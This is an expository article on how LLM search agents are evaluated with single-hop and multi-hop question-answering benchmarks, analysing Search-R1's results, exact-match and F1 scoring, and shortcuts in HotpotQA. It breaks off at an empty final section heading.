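# Multi-hop and single-hop question answering as tests of language-model search agents

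## Single-hop and multi-hop questions, and how search agents are scored on them

A search agent is a language model that decides when to search a collection of documents, what to search for and when to answer. Researchers mostly test such agents on factual questions with short answers, which they divide into single-hop and multi-hop questions. A hop is one step of finding or inferring a fact on the way to an answer. A single-hop question needs one fact or passage. A multi-hop question needs two or more facts that the agent has to combine, and often the agent needs the first fact to know what to look for next. Researchers commonly report scores for both kinds, and readers tend to take the difference as a sign of how well an agent reasons across steps.

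Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) point out in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* that a "hop" can mean a move between documents in one dataset and a move between sections of a single long document in another.

### What an agent does with each kind

An agent can answer the question "Who was the first President of Namibia?" with one search. It writes a query, gets back a few passages, reads in one of them that the first president was Sam Nujoma, and answers.

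Now take "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" It comes from a dataset that Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, assembled out of single-hop questions. It splits into two sub-questions: who the first president was, and who succeeded Sam Nujoma. The agent's first search is the same as before. Once it has read Nujoma's name it can write a second query, which the wording of the original question could not have supplied, and the passages that come back name Hifikepunye Pohamba. Nujoma is the bridge entity here, meaning the person, place or thing that answers one sub-question and that the agent needs in order to ask the next. (A lucky first search might return a biography of Nujoma that also names the successor, and then the agent can skip the second search.)

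Some questions require longer chains, such as a four-hop question in MuSiQue about when Napoleon occupied a certain city. The only clue to the city is that the mother of the woman who introduced Louis XVI style at court died there. The agent has to identify the woman as Marie Antoinette, her mother as Maria Theresa, and the city as Vienna before it can find the year, 1805.

*Search-R1* (2025) describes a typical way to run this loop. The model writes its reasoning, then a search query between two special markers. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues reasoning. Experimenters usually cap the number of rounds. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, allow up to four searches per question, each returning three passages from Wikipedia.

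In one-shot retrieval, the older and simpler alternative, the system searches once with the question itself as the query and answers from the passages that come back. This should do as well as an agent on the first Namibia question, but it may fail on the second. Search engines rank passages by their resemblance to the query, and the passage with the second fact may have little in common with the question.

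Qi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*, measured how often a search using a question's own words finds the paragraphs needed to answer it. Their example asks which novel by the author of *Armada* Steven Spielberg will turn into a film. The question doesn't name the author, Ernest Cline, so a search using its words is unlikely to find the page about him. They indexed the opening paragraphs of about 5.2 million Wikipedia articles and searched with the full text of two-hop questions, each of which needs two particular paragraphs. The top ten results included the easier paragraph for 87.85% of the questions and the harder one for only 36.91%. Their own system searched twice, keeping five results each time, and wrote the second query after reading the first results. Its ten results included the easier paragraph for 89.91%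 of the questions and the harder one for 61.01%.

An agent can have a search loop and still use it badly. Sun and colleagues show two agents answering a MuSiQue question about the father of the performer of *Je dis aime*. Their own agent searched for the performer, found Matthieu Chedid, and searched again to confirm that his father was Louis Chedid. The other agent, HiPRAG, combined both steps in one query. The results included the right performer but also another musician, Thomas Dutronc, and HiPRAG answered with Dutronc's father.

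### Bridge questions, comparison questions and two test settings

The questions in Qi and colleagues' experiment came from HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of some 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Most are of two main types. A bridge question leaves unnamed an entity that the agent must identify first. To answer "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the agent must identify Thom Yorke before looking up his date of birth. A comparison question names both of its subjects, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" The agent can look up the two players in either order, or at once, and then count and compare their teams. In a sample of 100 questions, Yang and colleagues judged that 42 required finding a bridge entity before the second hop, 27 were comparisons, and 15 asked for something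 that meets several conditions at once, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player with a particular nickname.

How hard each type of question is depends on whether the model is given the evidence or has to search for it. In the supplied-passage setting, the tester gives the model a small set of passages containing the needed evidence and distractors, which are passages that do not support the right answer. HotpotQA supplies two needed paragraphs and eight distractors; MuSiQue supplies 20 paragraphs in all. In the full-corpus setting, the agent must find the evidence in a whole collection, such as Wikipedia or the web. Mavi and colleagues call the two settings closed-domain and open-domain.

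Yang and colleagues tested the same 2018 baseline model in both settings. With supplied passages, it gave exactly the stored answer to 43.41% of bridge questions and 48.55% of comparison questions. When it had to rely on a single search over Wikipedia, the bridge figure fell to 19.76% and the comparison figure only to 43.87%. A search on the question's own words will usually find passages about both things being compared, since the question names them, but will often miss the second passage needed for a bridge question, whose subject the question usually doesn't name. Since the model was the same in both runs, much of what looks like weak multi-hop reasoning in the full-corpus setting can be weak retrieval.

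Search agents work in the full-corpus setting, even on questions that came with their own passages. For example, *GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) drops the 20 paragraphs supplied with each MuSiQue question and makes every agent search 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

### The seven usual test sets

The same seven question sets recur across the current literature. *Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) train their agents quite differently, but both use these seven sets and split them into the same two groups.

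| Test set | Origin of the questions | Hops | Questions used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real queries to Google Search | 1 | 3,610 (test) |
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions by trivia enthusiasts | 1 | 11,313 (test) |
| PopQA | Templates filled in from Wikidata, often on obscure subjects | 1 | 14,267 (test) |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers' questions on pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs | 2 | 7,405 (development) |
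| 2WikiMultihopQA | Hand-made rules for combining facts from Wikidata and Wikipedia | 2 or 4 | 12,576 (development) |
| MuSiQue | Combinations of single-hop questions from older datasets | 2 to 4 | 2,417 (development) |
| Bamboogle | Hand-written questions that a search engine got wrong | 2 | 125 (test) |

Salemi and colleagues use official test splits only where these are public, so for three of the multi-hop sets they test on the development split, the portion that dataset builders publish for tuning.

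The labels "single-hop" and "multi-hop" describe whole datasets, and individual questions do not always fit them. TriviaQA questions often have a compound structure, as Salemi and colleagues note, but one document can typically supply the answer. Papers that use the same dataset may also test on different questions from it. MuSiQue's development split has 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions, but *Search From the Start* (2026) keeps only the two-hop ones, so its MuSiQue score covers roughly half the set. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) samples 1,000 questions from each of the six large datasets and uses all of Bamboogle.

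Averages need the same care because the sets differ so much in size. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) gives all seven equal weight in its overall score, so one Bamboogle question counts for as much as 114 PopQA questions. Sun and colleagues weight by the number of questions, so Bamboogle barely affects the average and 2WikiMultihopQA makes up more than half of the multi-hop group. Neither choice is wrong, but weighting by the number of questions will make an agent that is good at 2WikiMultihopQA's rule-made questions look better at multi-hop questions in general.

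Sun et al. and Salemi et al. both train on one single-hop dataset, Natural Questions, and one multi-hop dataset, HotpotQA. They use the other five datasets to test whether the skill transfers.

### Exact match and token F1

Each question comes with a reference answer or a list of accepted answers. A scoring program compares the agent's answer with the reference and computes two scores, both following the definitions in *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset. Before comparing, the program puts both texts in lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

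Exact match is then all or nothing. For a cleaned answer $a$ and a set $R$ of cleaned reference answers,

$$\mathrm{EM}(a, R) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = r \text{ for some } r \in R \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let $c$ be the number of words that the answer and a reference have in common, regardless of order. Precision is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, $P = c/|a|$, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, $Q = c/|r|$. The score is their harmonic mean:

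$$F_1(a, r) = \frac{2PQ}{P + Q} = \frac{2c}{|a| + |r|}.$$

If a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest F1. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions, and many papers multiply it by 100.

If an agent answers the second Namibia question with "President Hifikepunye Pohamba." and the only reference answer is "Hifikepunye Pohamba", clean-up removes the full stop and converts capitals to lower case but leaves "president". The texts still differ, so exact match is 0. Two of the answer's three words match the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both of the reference's words appear in the answer, so recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. If the agent had written only "Pohamba", precision would be 1, recall 1/2 and F1 about 0.67, and exact match would still be 0.

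A correct answer can thus score zero by exact match, which is that measure's best-known fault. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, but on multi-hop questions this can reward a wrong answer. The right answer to the *Je dis aime* question is Louis Chedid. An agent that stops one hop early and names his son, Matthieu Chedid, gets an F1 of 0.5 because one of the two words matches the reference.

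Some papers loosen exact match. Sun and colleagues use "cover exact match", which counts an answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere inside it, so "President Hifikepunye Pohamba" would pass. This is more lenient than ordinary exact match, so scores from the two metrics can't be ranked together, even on the same questions.

### Why test on both kinds

Single-hop questions test whether an agent can retrieve one fact. To do this, it has to write a usable query, pick the right passage, copy out the right name or date, and stop searching at the right point. Multi-hop questions also test whether the agent can work out what to look for first, use each result in the next query, and combine the results into an answer.

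Salemi and colleagues' results show why search agents need to be tested on both single-hop and multi-hop questions. With the same model and search engine, they compared one-shot retrieval with Search-o1, a method that prompts a model to search repeatedly without extra training. Repeated search made little difference on single-hop questions, where token F1 went from 0.507 to 0.477 on Natural Questions, from 0.447 to 0.432 on PopQA, and from 0.707 to 0.732 on TriviaQA. F1 rose on all four multi-hop sets, including from 0.149 to 0.226 on MuSiQue and from 0.338 to 0.616 on Bamboogle, though the Bamboogle figure is the least certain because that set is small. Testing only on single-hop questions would therefore have suggested that repeated search has little benefit. But IRCoT, an earlier prompting method that also alternates reasoning with retrieval, did worse than one-shot retrieval on every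 multi-hop set in the same comparison, so more searching helps only when the agent makes good use of what it finds.

Agents search more on multi-hop questions, but the number of searches does not reliably indicate the number of hops. Sun and colleagues' agent averages 1.19 searches on single-hop questions and 2.23 on multi-hop ones, about what one would expect from the labels. The agent in *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* averages 1.99 and 2.53, so it typically searches about twice even when a question requires only one fact.

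An agent that handles each hop of a multi-hop question as well as it handles a single-hop question will score lower on the multi-hop set, because it has to get every hop right. If it gets each hop right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and cannot bypass any of them, it gets a $k$-hop question right with probability $p^k$. At $p = 0.8$, that is 0.64 for two hops and 0.41 for four.

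## Search-R1: one agent tested on both kinds of question

Researchers at the University of Illinois, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google presented the agent Search-R1 in 2025 and tested it on the seven usual question sets. Other teams have since reused its search engine, training questions or code, and they often compare their scores with Search-R1's. Its results are also useful for comparing single-hop and multi-hop scores, because one agent answered both kinds of question under the same conditions.

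### How the agent searches and learns

In a short prompt, the developers tell the model to reason whenever it gets new information, search if it lacks some knowledge, and otherwise answer without explanation. Each search returns the three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that a retrieval model called E5 rates closest to the query. The agent has at most four rounds, each of which ends in a search or an answer.

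In one example from *Search-R1*, the agent has to find the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. It searches for the fragrance, reads that the singer is Britney Spears, searches for her birthplace and finds McComb, Mississippi. It then runs an unnecessary search for McComb. A version of the model trained to reason without a search engine guesses that the singer is Beyoncé and answers Houston.

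The developers gave the model no examples of good searches to copy. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. The only reward is exact match on the final answer. Training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EM}(a, R)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

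where $a$ is the agent's answer and $R$ the set of reference answers. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is a weak one, since $\beta$ is only 0.001.

By default, the developers use PPO (proximal policy optimization). A second network learns to predict the reward, and each update favours attempts that did better than predicted. They also try GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops the second network and compares each attempt with four other attempts at the same question.

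The passages in an attempt come from Wikipedia, not from the model, so the developers leave them out of the update. When they left the passages in, a model with 7 billion parameters scored on average 7.6 points lower on the single-hop sets and 9.6 points lower on the multi-hop sets.

With this reward, an attempt that identifies Britney Spears but gets her birthplace wrong scores zero, the same as an attempt that finds nothing. The agent has to learn from final answers alone that a second search can help. The 7B model (7 billion parameters) does learn to search more as training goes on.

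The training questions come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The starting models are from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. Each size comes in a "base" version, which has only been trained to predict text, and an "instruct" version, which has also been trained to follow instructions.

### Results with the 7B model

*Search-R1* reports an overall average of 43.1% for the 7B base version and 30.4% for one-shot retrieval. The scores for the individual sets, given in the table as exact match in percent, are more informative. The group averages count each set equally, and the last column is Search-R1's lead over one-shot retrieval in percentage points.

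| Test set | Direct answering | One-shot retrieval | Reasoning training, no search | Search-R1 (base) | Lead over one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.4 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 48.0 | 13.1 |
| TriviaQA | 40.8 | 58.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 | 5.3 |
| PopQA | 14.0 | 39.2 | 20.2 | 45.7 | 6.5 |
| **Single-hop average** | 22.7 | 44.2 | 34.6 | 52.5 | 8.3 |
| HotpotQA | 18.3 | 29.9 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 13.4 |
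| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.0 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 14.7 |
| MuSiQue | 3.1 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 43.2 | 22.4 |
| **Multi-hop average** | 14.6 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 36.1 | 16.1 |

Compared with answering directly, one search adds 21.5 points on single-hop questions but only 5.4 on multi-hop questions, and it slightly lowers the score on 2WikiMultihopQA. This would be expected if a search using the question's own words usually misses the second passage. With a 14B model, one search adds 12.5 points on single-hop questions and 0.2 on multi-hop questions.

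By contrast, the trained agent's lead over one-shot retrieval is about twice as large on multi-hop questions, at 16.1 points compared with 8.3 on single-hop questions. With the 14B model, the leads are 25.6 and 11.8 points. A likely explanation is that Search-R1 has learned to follow one search with another, which helps mainly on multi-hop questions.

I would accept part of that reading, but one problem is its choice of baseline. The one-shot system was not trained on these questions, so Search-R1 differs from it both in being able to search repeatedly and in having been trained. The experiment has no system trained to use exactly one search. If the baseline is the model trained to reason without search, Search-R1's lead is larger on single-hop questions (17.9 points) than on multi-hop questions (13.7 points). Access to a search engine therefore does not help more on multi-hop questions in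 general, but a single search without training achieves notably little on them.

A search loop is also not enough without training. Search-o1, which has only the loop, averages 24.2% on the single-hop sets and 17.9% on the multi-hop sets with the same 7B model, both below one-shot retrieval. In Salemi and colleagues' comparison, however, Search-o1 raised token F1 on every multi-hop set, so the result depends on the model and the scoring as well as the method.

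### The 3B model: a reversal that one average conceals

With the smaller 3B model, the better starting version depends on the kind of question.

| 3B model | Single-hop average | Multi-hop average | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot retrieval | 42.6 | 15.2 | 27.0 |
| Search-R1 (base) | 47.6 | 17.4 | 30.3 |
| Search-R1 (instruct) | 42.1 | 25.3 | 32.5 |

The base version scores 5.5 points higher than the instruct version on single-hop questions and 7.9 points lower on multi-hop ones. The same reversal appears when the developers train with GRPO instead of PPO. A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the instruct version is somewhat better all round.

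The 3B base version also differs from the larger models in that its lead over one-shot retrieval is smaller on multi-hop questions (2.2 points) than on single-hop ones (5.0). On MuSiQue and Bamboogle, it scores within a point of one-shot retrieval. An agent that had learned to search once and then answer would get similar scores, but the developers report search counts only for a 7B model.

Even the instruct version's lead in the last column depends on Bamboogle, which has only 125 of the nearly 52,000 test questions but counts for a seventh of the average. The instruct version got 33 Bamboogle questions right and the base version 11, a gap too wide to be explained by chance in which questions the set includes. Without Bamboogle, the base version leads by 33.9% to 33.5%. It also leads, by 38.6% to 37.7%, if every question counts equally, assuming the usual test-set sizes.

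### Sampling error and training runs

For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Search-R1 scored 43.2% on Bamboogle, with a margin of error of 8.7 points either way, so its true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 52%. It scored 45.7% on PopQA, a much larger dataset, where the margin is only 0.8 points. An average over datasets nevertheless gives both scores equal weight.

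The 7B model's main result still holds despite this. Its average lead over one-shot retrieval on multi-hop questions is 16.1 points, while the multi-hop average has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, nearly all of it due to Bamboogle. If every question is counted equally, the leads are 6.9 points on single-hop questions and 14.2 on multi-hop ones, still a ratio of about two to one.

These margins cover only the choice of questions. Training also adds variation, which can be larger. When the developers switched the 7B base version from PPO to GRPO, its averages fell from 52.5% to 44.8% on single-hop sets and from 36.1% to 27.7% on multi-hop sets. The instruct version trailed the base version on both groups under PPO but led on both under GRPO. A difference of a few points between two agents, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

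### What differs between the groups besides hops

If the two groups differed only in the number of hops, an agent that gets 52.5% of single facts right should get about 28% of two-hop questions right, since each requires two facts. Search-R1 gets 43.3% on HotpotQA. The facts in HotpotQA may be easier to find than those in the single-hop sets, or the agent may be able to skip some of them. Scoring also contributes to the difference, because exact match checks only the final answer. An agent that finds the right bridge entity is not penalized for writing its name in an unusual form.

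The questions also differ in their sources, which range from real Google searches to hand-made rules, and in their types of answer. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question about whether the Laleli Mosque and the Esma Sultan Mansion are in the same neighbourhood. The answer is no, and a guesser has an even chance of getting it right. Few single-hop questions about a name or a date are as easy to guess.

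Search-R1 was trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and its leads over one-shot retrieval on those two sets are almost equal, at 13.1 and 13.4 points. The gap between single-hop and multi-hop questions comes entirely from the other five sets, where the lead averages 5.9 points on single-hop questions and 17.0 on multi-hop ones. This may be because the skill of searching again transfers to new multi-hop sets, while much of what the agent learns from Natural Questions is specific to that set.

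Results from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the training answers, give some support to the second half of this. Fine-tuning raises the 7B model's score from 13.4% to 31.8% on Natural Questions but lowers it from 40.8% to 35.4% on TriviaQA and from 14.0% to 12.1% on PopQA. The model has probably learned what a typical Natural Questions answer looks like, because better recall of facts should not lower its scores on two other sets of factual questions.

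### Learning the answer format

An exact-match reward encourages this because it credits only answers in the expected form. Untrained systems get no such practice. With the 7B model, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, scores below direct answering on six of the seven sets. On TriviaQA it gets 18.5%, against 40.8% for direct answering. With the 3B model it gets 3.2% on TriviaQA and answers no Bamboogle questions correctly. The scoring program is probably rejecting the form of the answers, since a few sentences of reasoning are unlikely to erase that much knowledge. If so, part of any trained agent's lead over a prompted one comes from formatting.

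We can estimate how large that part is on multi-hop questions from another agent. In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7B instruct model on MuSiQue alone and scored its answers both by exact match and with a second language model that judged whether they were correct. Averaged over the four multi-hop sets, their agent beat one-shot retrieval by 17.8 points on exact match and by 20.4 points according to the judge. Formatting can't explain this lead, because it persists under the judge, where formatting doesn't matter. However, they tested no single-hop sets, so their results don't show how much of Search-R1's smaller single-hop lead comes from formatting.

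Fan and colleagues found a counter-example to this pattern. They retrained Search-R1 on a sample of the same two training sets and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. Its lead over one-shot retrieval was then about the same on both kinds of question, at 2.8 points on the three single-hop sets and 2.7 on three multi-hop sets (Bamboogle was left out). The multi-hop average includes a lead of 16.8 points on HotpotQA and a deficit of 6.6 on MuSiQue. Their one-shot system scored 21.0% on MuSiQue and 19.0% on HotpotQA, whereas the one-shot system in *Search-R1* scored 5.8% on MuSiQue and 29.9% on HotpotQA. This difference is strange enough that the counter-example isn't decisive, but the two-to-one ratio clearly depends on the setup.

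### Comparing Search-R1 with other agents

*ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists how the developers of seven search agents tested them. No two agents in the list have the same combination of test sets, training sets, corpus and metric. Four teams used all seven question sets, and three used only the multi-hop ones. Two agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, two a 2019 copy and three the live web. The teams scored answers by exact match, looser forms of exact match, token F1, a model judge or some combination of these.

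The list also wrongly gives Search-R1's training sets as Natural Questions and TriviaQA, when the second was HotpotQA. Anyone relying on it would think that Search-R1 was not trained on multi-hop questions, and would attribute its multi-hop scores entirely to transfer from single-hop training.

ReSeek is an agent that judges after each search whether the results were useful. Li and colleagues trained it on the same questions as Search-R1 and emphasize its multi-hop results. Yet with the 7B instruct model, it leads Search-R1 by 7.0 points on the single-hop average and only 1.3 on the multi-hop average. They compare it with the instruct version of Search-R1, which is fair because both agents start from the same model. The base version of Search-R1 averages 43.1% over the seven sets, higher than ReSeek's 42.3%.

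They also varied the number of rounds allowed, using the 3B instruct model. The agents they compared with ReSeek improved a lot when the limit rose from one round to two, which is enough for one search and an answer. Third and fourth rounds added little or no improvement. These results are averaged over all the test sets, so they could hide a benefit on multi-hop questions, but they are a reason to doubt that most of small agents' gains come from repeated searching.

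Search-R1's scores are no longer the state of the art. In *A2TGPO*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a method that rewards each search for raising the probability the model gives the right answer. Their agent beats Search-R1 on all seven sets, by about one point on TriviaQA and 9.5 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. Its averages, with each set weighted equally, are 55.5% on single-hop questions and 42.2% on multi-hop ones. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, reaches 56.5% and 45.6%. The improvement over Search-R1 is again larger on the multi-hop sets.

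The new reward accounts for only part of that improvement. In the same study, plain GRPO with an exact-match reward and a penalty for badly formatted output averages 52.2% on single-hop questions and 39.5% on multi-hop questions with Qwen2.5-7B. That run allowed up to six searches and made 16 attempts at each training question, while Search-R1 allowed four rounds and made five attempts under GRPO. A2TGPO reports a multi-hop average of 45.75% for its 7B agent, higher than 42.2%, because it counts every question equally. Comparing that figure with Search-R1's 36.1% would overstate the improvement by more than half.

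### Rewarding the searches themselves

The larger multi-hop effect appears again in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026). A reward for the final answer does not distinguish a half-successful search from a useless one, so the researchers built 14,000 training questions with a record of which passages support each step. They rewarded the final answer by token F1 and also gave each search credit, relative to other attempts at the same question, for the supporting passages it was the first to find.

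They trained the same 4B model with and without this credit and tested it on up to 512 questions from each of the seven sets. The credit raised F1 by 4.81 points on multi-hop questions (from 46.26 to 51.07) and by 1.23 points on single-hop questions (from 56.65 to 57.88). In a control run, they shuffled the credit among attempts, so it often went to the wrong search. F1 was higher with correctly assigned credit than with shuffled credit, by 3.73 points on multi-hop questions and 0.39 on single-hop ones.

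The credit seems to improve searching more than reasoning. On 1,200 held-out questions the team made, the agent found an average of 32.0% of the supporting evidence, up from 27.5%, with almost the same number of searches. When the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good. An agent can therefore do better on multi-hop questions by finding more passages, without getting much better at combining them.

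Huang and colleagues warn that their two groups contain different datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hop count. Their training data are another reason for caution, because 11,500 of the 14,000 questions have two or more hops, which gave the agent far more practice with credit on multi-hop questions. Their own questions would allow a cleaner test, since all begin with "What is the name of" and range from one hop to four. But the team reports results for the 1,200 held-out questions only as a single group, and 507 of those share some evidence with the training questions.

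## HotpotQA: two-step questions answered in one step

Search-R1 scores higher on HotpotQA than its single-hop results would predict if every HotpotQA question required two facts. One possible reason is that many of them require only one. Several groups of researchers found evidence of this in 2019, six years before Search-R1.

### How crowd workers wrote the questions

Yang and colleagues wanted questions that a reader could answer only by combining two Wikipedia articles. In pilot studies, crowd workers struggled to write meaningful questions about most arbitrary sets of paragraphs, so the team used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to pair articles. If the opening paragraph of article *a* links to article *b*, the subject of *b* can usually serve as a bridge entity connecting the two. The team drew linked pairs at random but limited *b* to hand-picked pages, because articles that link to a country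 may have little in common with it, and few workers can write a good question about a technical subject such as the IPv4 protocol.

For each HotpotQA question, a worker read the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that supported the answer. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other names Wood as the singer of Malfunkshun.

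For comparison questions, the researchers drew pairs of items from 42 lists of similar things. They noticed that a reader could answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from the Iron Maiden article alone, so they had workers write some yes/no questions instead, such as "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?"

Yang and colleagues also tried to screen out easy questions. They checked samples from the most productive workers, and if nearly all of a worker's sampled questions could be answered from one paragraph, they moved everything by that worker into an easy part of the training set. They then moved out the questions that their own models answered correctly and confidently. Developers now test search agents on the 7,405 development questions, which come from the remainder. In a sample of 100 development and test questions, Yang and colleagues judged that only 6% needed just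 one paragraph.

The distractors were the weak point. For the supplied-passage setting, the researchers searched Wikipedia using the words of each question and added the eight best matches as distractors alongside the two needed paragraphs. Jiang and Bansal (2019) point out in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* that the workers never saw them. The workers therefore could not know whether the full set of ten would contain a second plausible answer, or whether a reader could spot the right one without taking the first step.

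### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) measured how well a model could answer questions without combining information from different paragraphs. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and had it read each paragraph separately, along with the question. For each paragraph, BERT produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer was the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

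With supplied passages, this model reached a token F1 of 67.08 out of 100. The best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019 had 69.76, and Yang and colleagues' baseline had 58.28. (The leaderboard used a hidden test set and Min and colleagues used the development questions, so small differences mean little.)

Their main example asks for the former name of the animal protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a Congolese reserve. The question is meant to take two steps, since one paragraph links the reserve to bonobos and another gives the bonobo's former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it and ignore the reserve. Of the eight distractors, five describe parks and nature reserves, two describe small islands, and one describes a French commune. The search for distractors probably matched the words "Réserve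 Naturelle" and returned more reserves. Readers would have needed the first step if it had returned other animals with former names.

This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without a step the question was meant to require. The model often needed very little of the question to find one. Min and colleagues cut each question down to five words, starting with the question word, so the bonobo question became "What is the former name". The model still scored 52.13.

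Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, found much the same with a model that scored each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, against 5.4% for random picks, though picking the sentence is easier than giving the answer. The same model scored 88.0% on SQuAD, where one sentence is usually enough. HotpotQA is therefore harder to solve sentence by sentence than an ordinary single-hop dataset, but much easier than its design implies.

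### Why one paragraph was often enough

Min and colleagues also tested graduate students in natural language processing on 200 bridge questions. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. Another group saw all but the paragraph needed for the first step and scored 82.06 F1.

To find out why, the researchers sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account.

| Category | Share | What the example asks for | Why it falls in this category |
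|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both steps | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology | The distractors include other universities |
| Weak distractors | 35% | The government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer | Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a post |
| Redundant clues | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, described as an industrialist and the father of modern American shipbuilding | The company had one founder, so the description adds nothing |
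| Single-hop as written | 8% | The release date of an album by Poison | One sentence gives the answer |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

A reader given the supplied passages could answer 69% of these questions in one step. That includes 35% with weak distractors, which may need both steps when an agent has to search all of Wikipedia, since it contains many actresses with government posts. Another 34% need only one step whatever the collection, though this figure has a margin of error of about nine points because the sample was only 100 questions.

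This is much higher than Yang and colleagues' estimate of 6%, which is close to the 8% of questions that are single-hop as written. They probably counted a question with a redundant clue as multi-hop, since its wording describes two facts. Their sample also included comparison questions.

If 27% of bridge questions need both steps, people should have lost more than about five points without the first paragraph. Guessing may explain some of the difference, since a reader who finds two or three universities among the paragraphs will sometimes choose the right one. Some of the students may also have known the answer already.

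### Comparison questions mostly resisted

Comparison questions make up about a fifth of the development set. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules and scored the single-paragraph model on each group. It scored 54.46 F1 on the 45% that always need both paragraphs, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" It scored 56.16 on another 36%, which need both paragraphs unless one is enough to determine the answer. For example, if one paragraph shows that *Hot Rod* is not a magazine, then *Hot Rod* and another title can't both be magazines. Most comparison questions offer two choices, so scores in the mid-50s are close to guessing.

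The model scored higher, at 70.54, on the 17% of questions that a reader can answer from one paragraph, such as "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" If Roth's paragraph says he came from England, the answer is Roth, and otherwise it is Childers. Yang and colleagues had spotted this flaw in the Iron Maiden question, but their yes/no questions only reduced it.

### The same model with all of Wikipedia

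The best defence of HotpotQA is that these shortcuts depend largely on the supplied passages. When Min and colleagues tested their model in the full-corpus setting, its score fell from 67.08 to about 38. They argue that the number of hops depends on both the question and the evidence, so a question that takes one step with ten paragraphs may take two with five million.

The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because systems designed for two steps dropped just as far. DecompRC, which splits a question into sub-questions, lost about 29 points, falling from 69.63 to 40.65. The similar losses suggest a common cause, and failed retrieval is the obvious candidate. Min and colleagues tested that explanation by changing the paragraphs their model could choose from.

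| Paragraphs available | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| Two needed paragraphs and eight distractors | 67.08 |
| Top 10 from one search of Wikipedia | 38.40 |
| Top 500 from one search | 39.12 |
| Top 500, plus the two needed paragraphs | 53.12 |

Adding the needed paragraphs to the 500 distractors raised the score by 14 points to 53.12, so failed retrieval caused about half of the fall from 67.08 to 39.12. The other 14 points reflect the much larger number of wrong paragraphs, and only some of that loss can come from questions that now needed two steps. The model scored 53.12 even though it could not combine paragraphs, which fits the finding that many questions need only one step in any collection of paragraphs.

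The bonobo question also shows that reading and searching can take different numbers of steps. The search missed the bonobo paragraph because the question never mentions bonobos. A reader who already has that paragraph can answer the question in one step, but an agent that has to search for it probably needs to first find out which animal the reserve protects.

One search still misses many needed pages. In *DetouR*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) searched 5.2 million Wikipedia abstracts with the question alone and found 66.6% of the needed pages. They also tested four search agents. Depending on the agent, 53% to 73% of the pages it never retrieved were one hyperlink away from a page in its top three results. This suggests that following links is a promising method, but HotpotQA is a favorable test of it because the dataset's builders chose the page pairs for bridge questions by following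 links.

### Harder distractors and retraining

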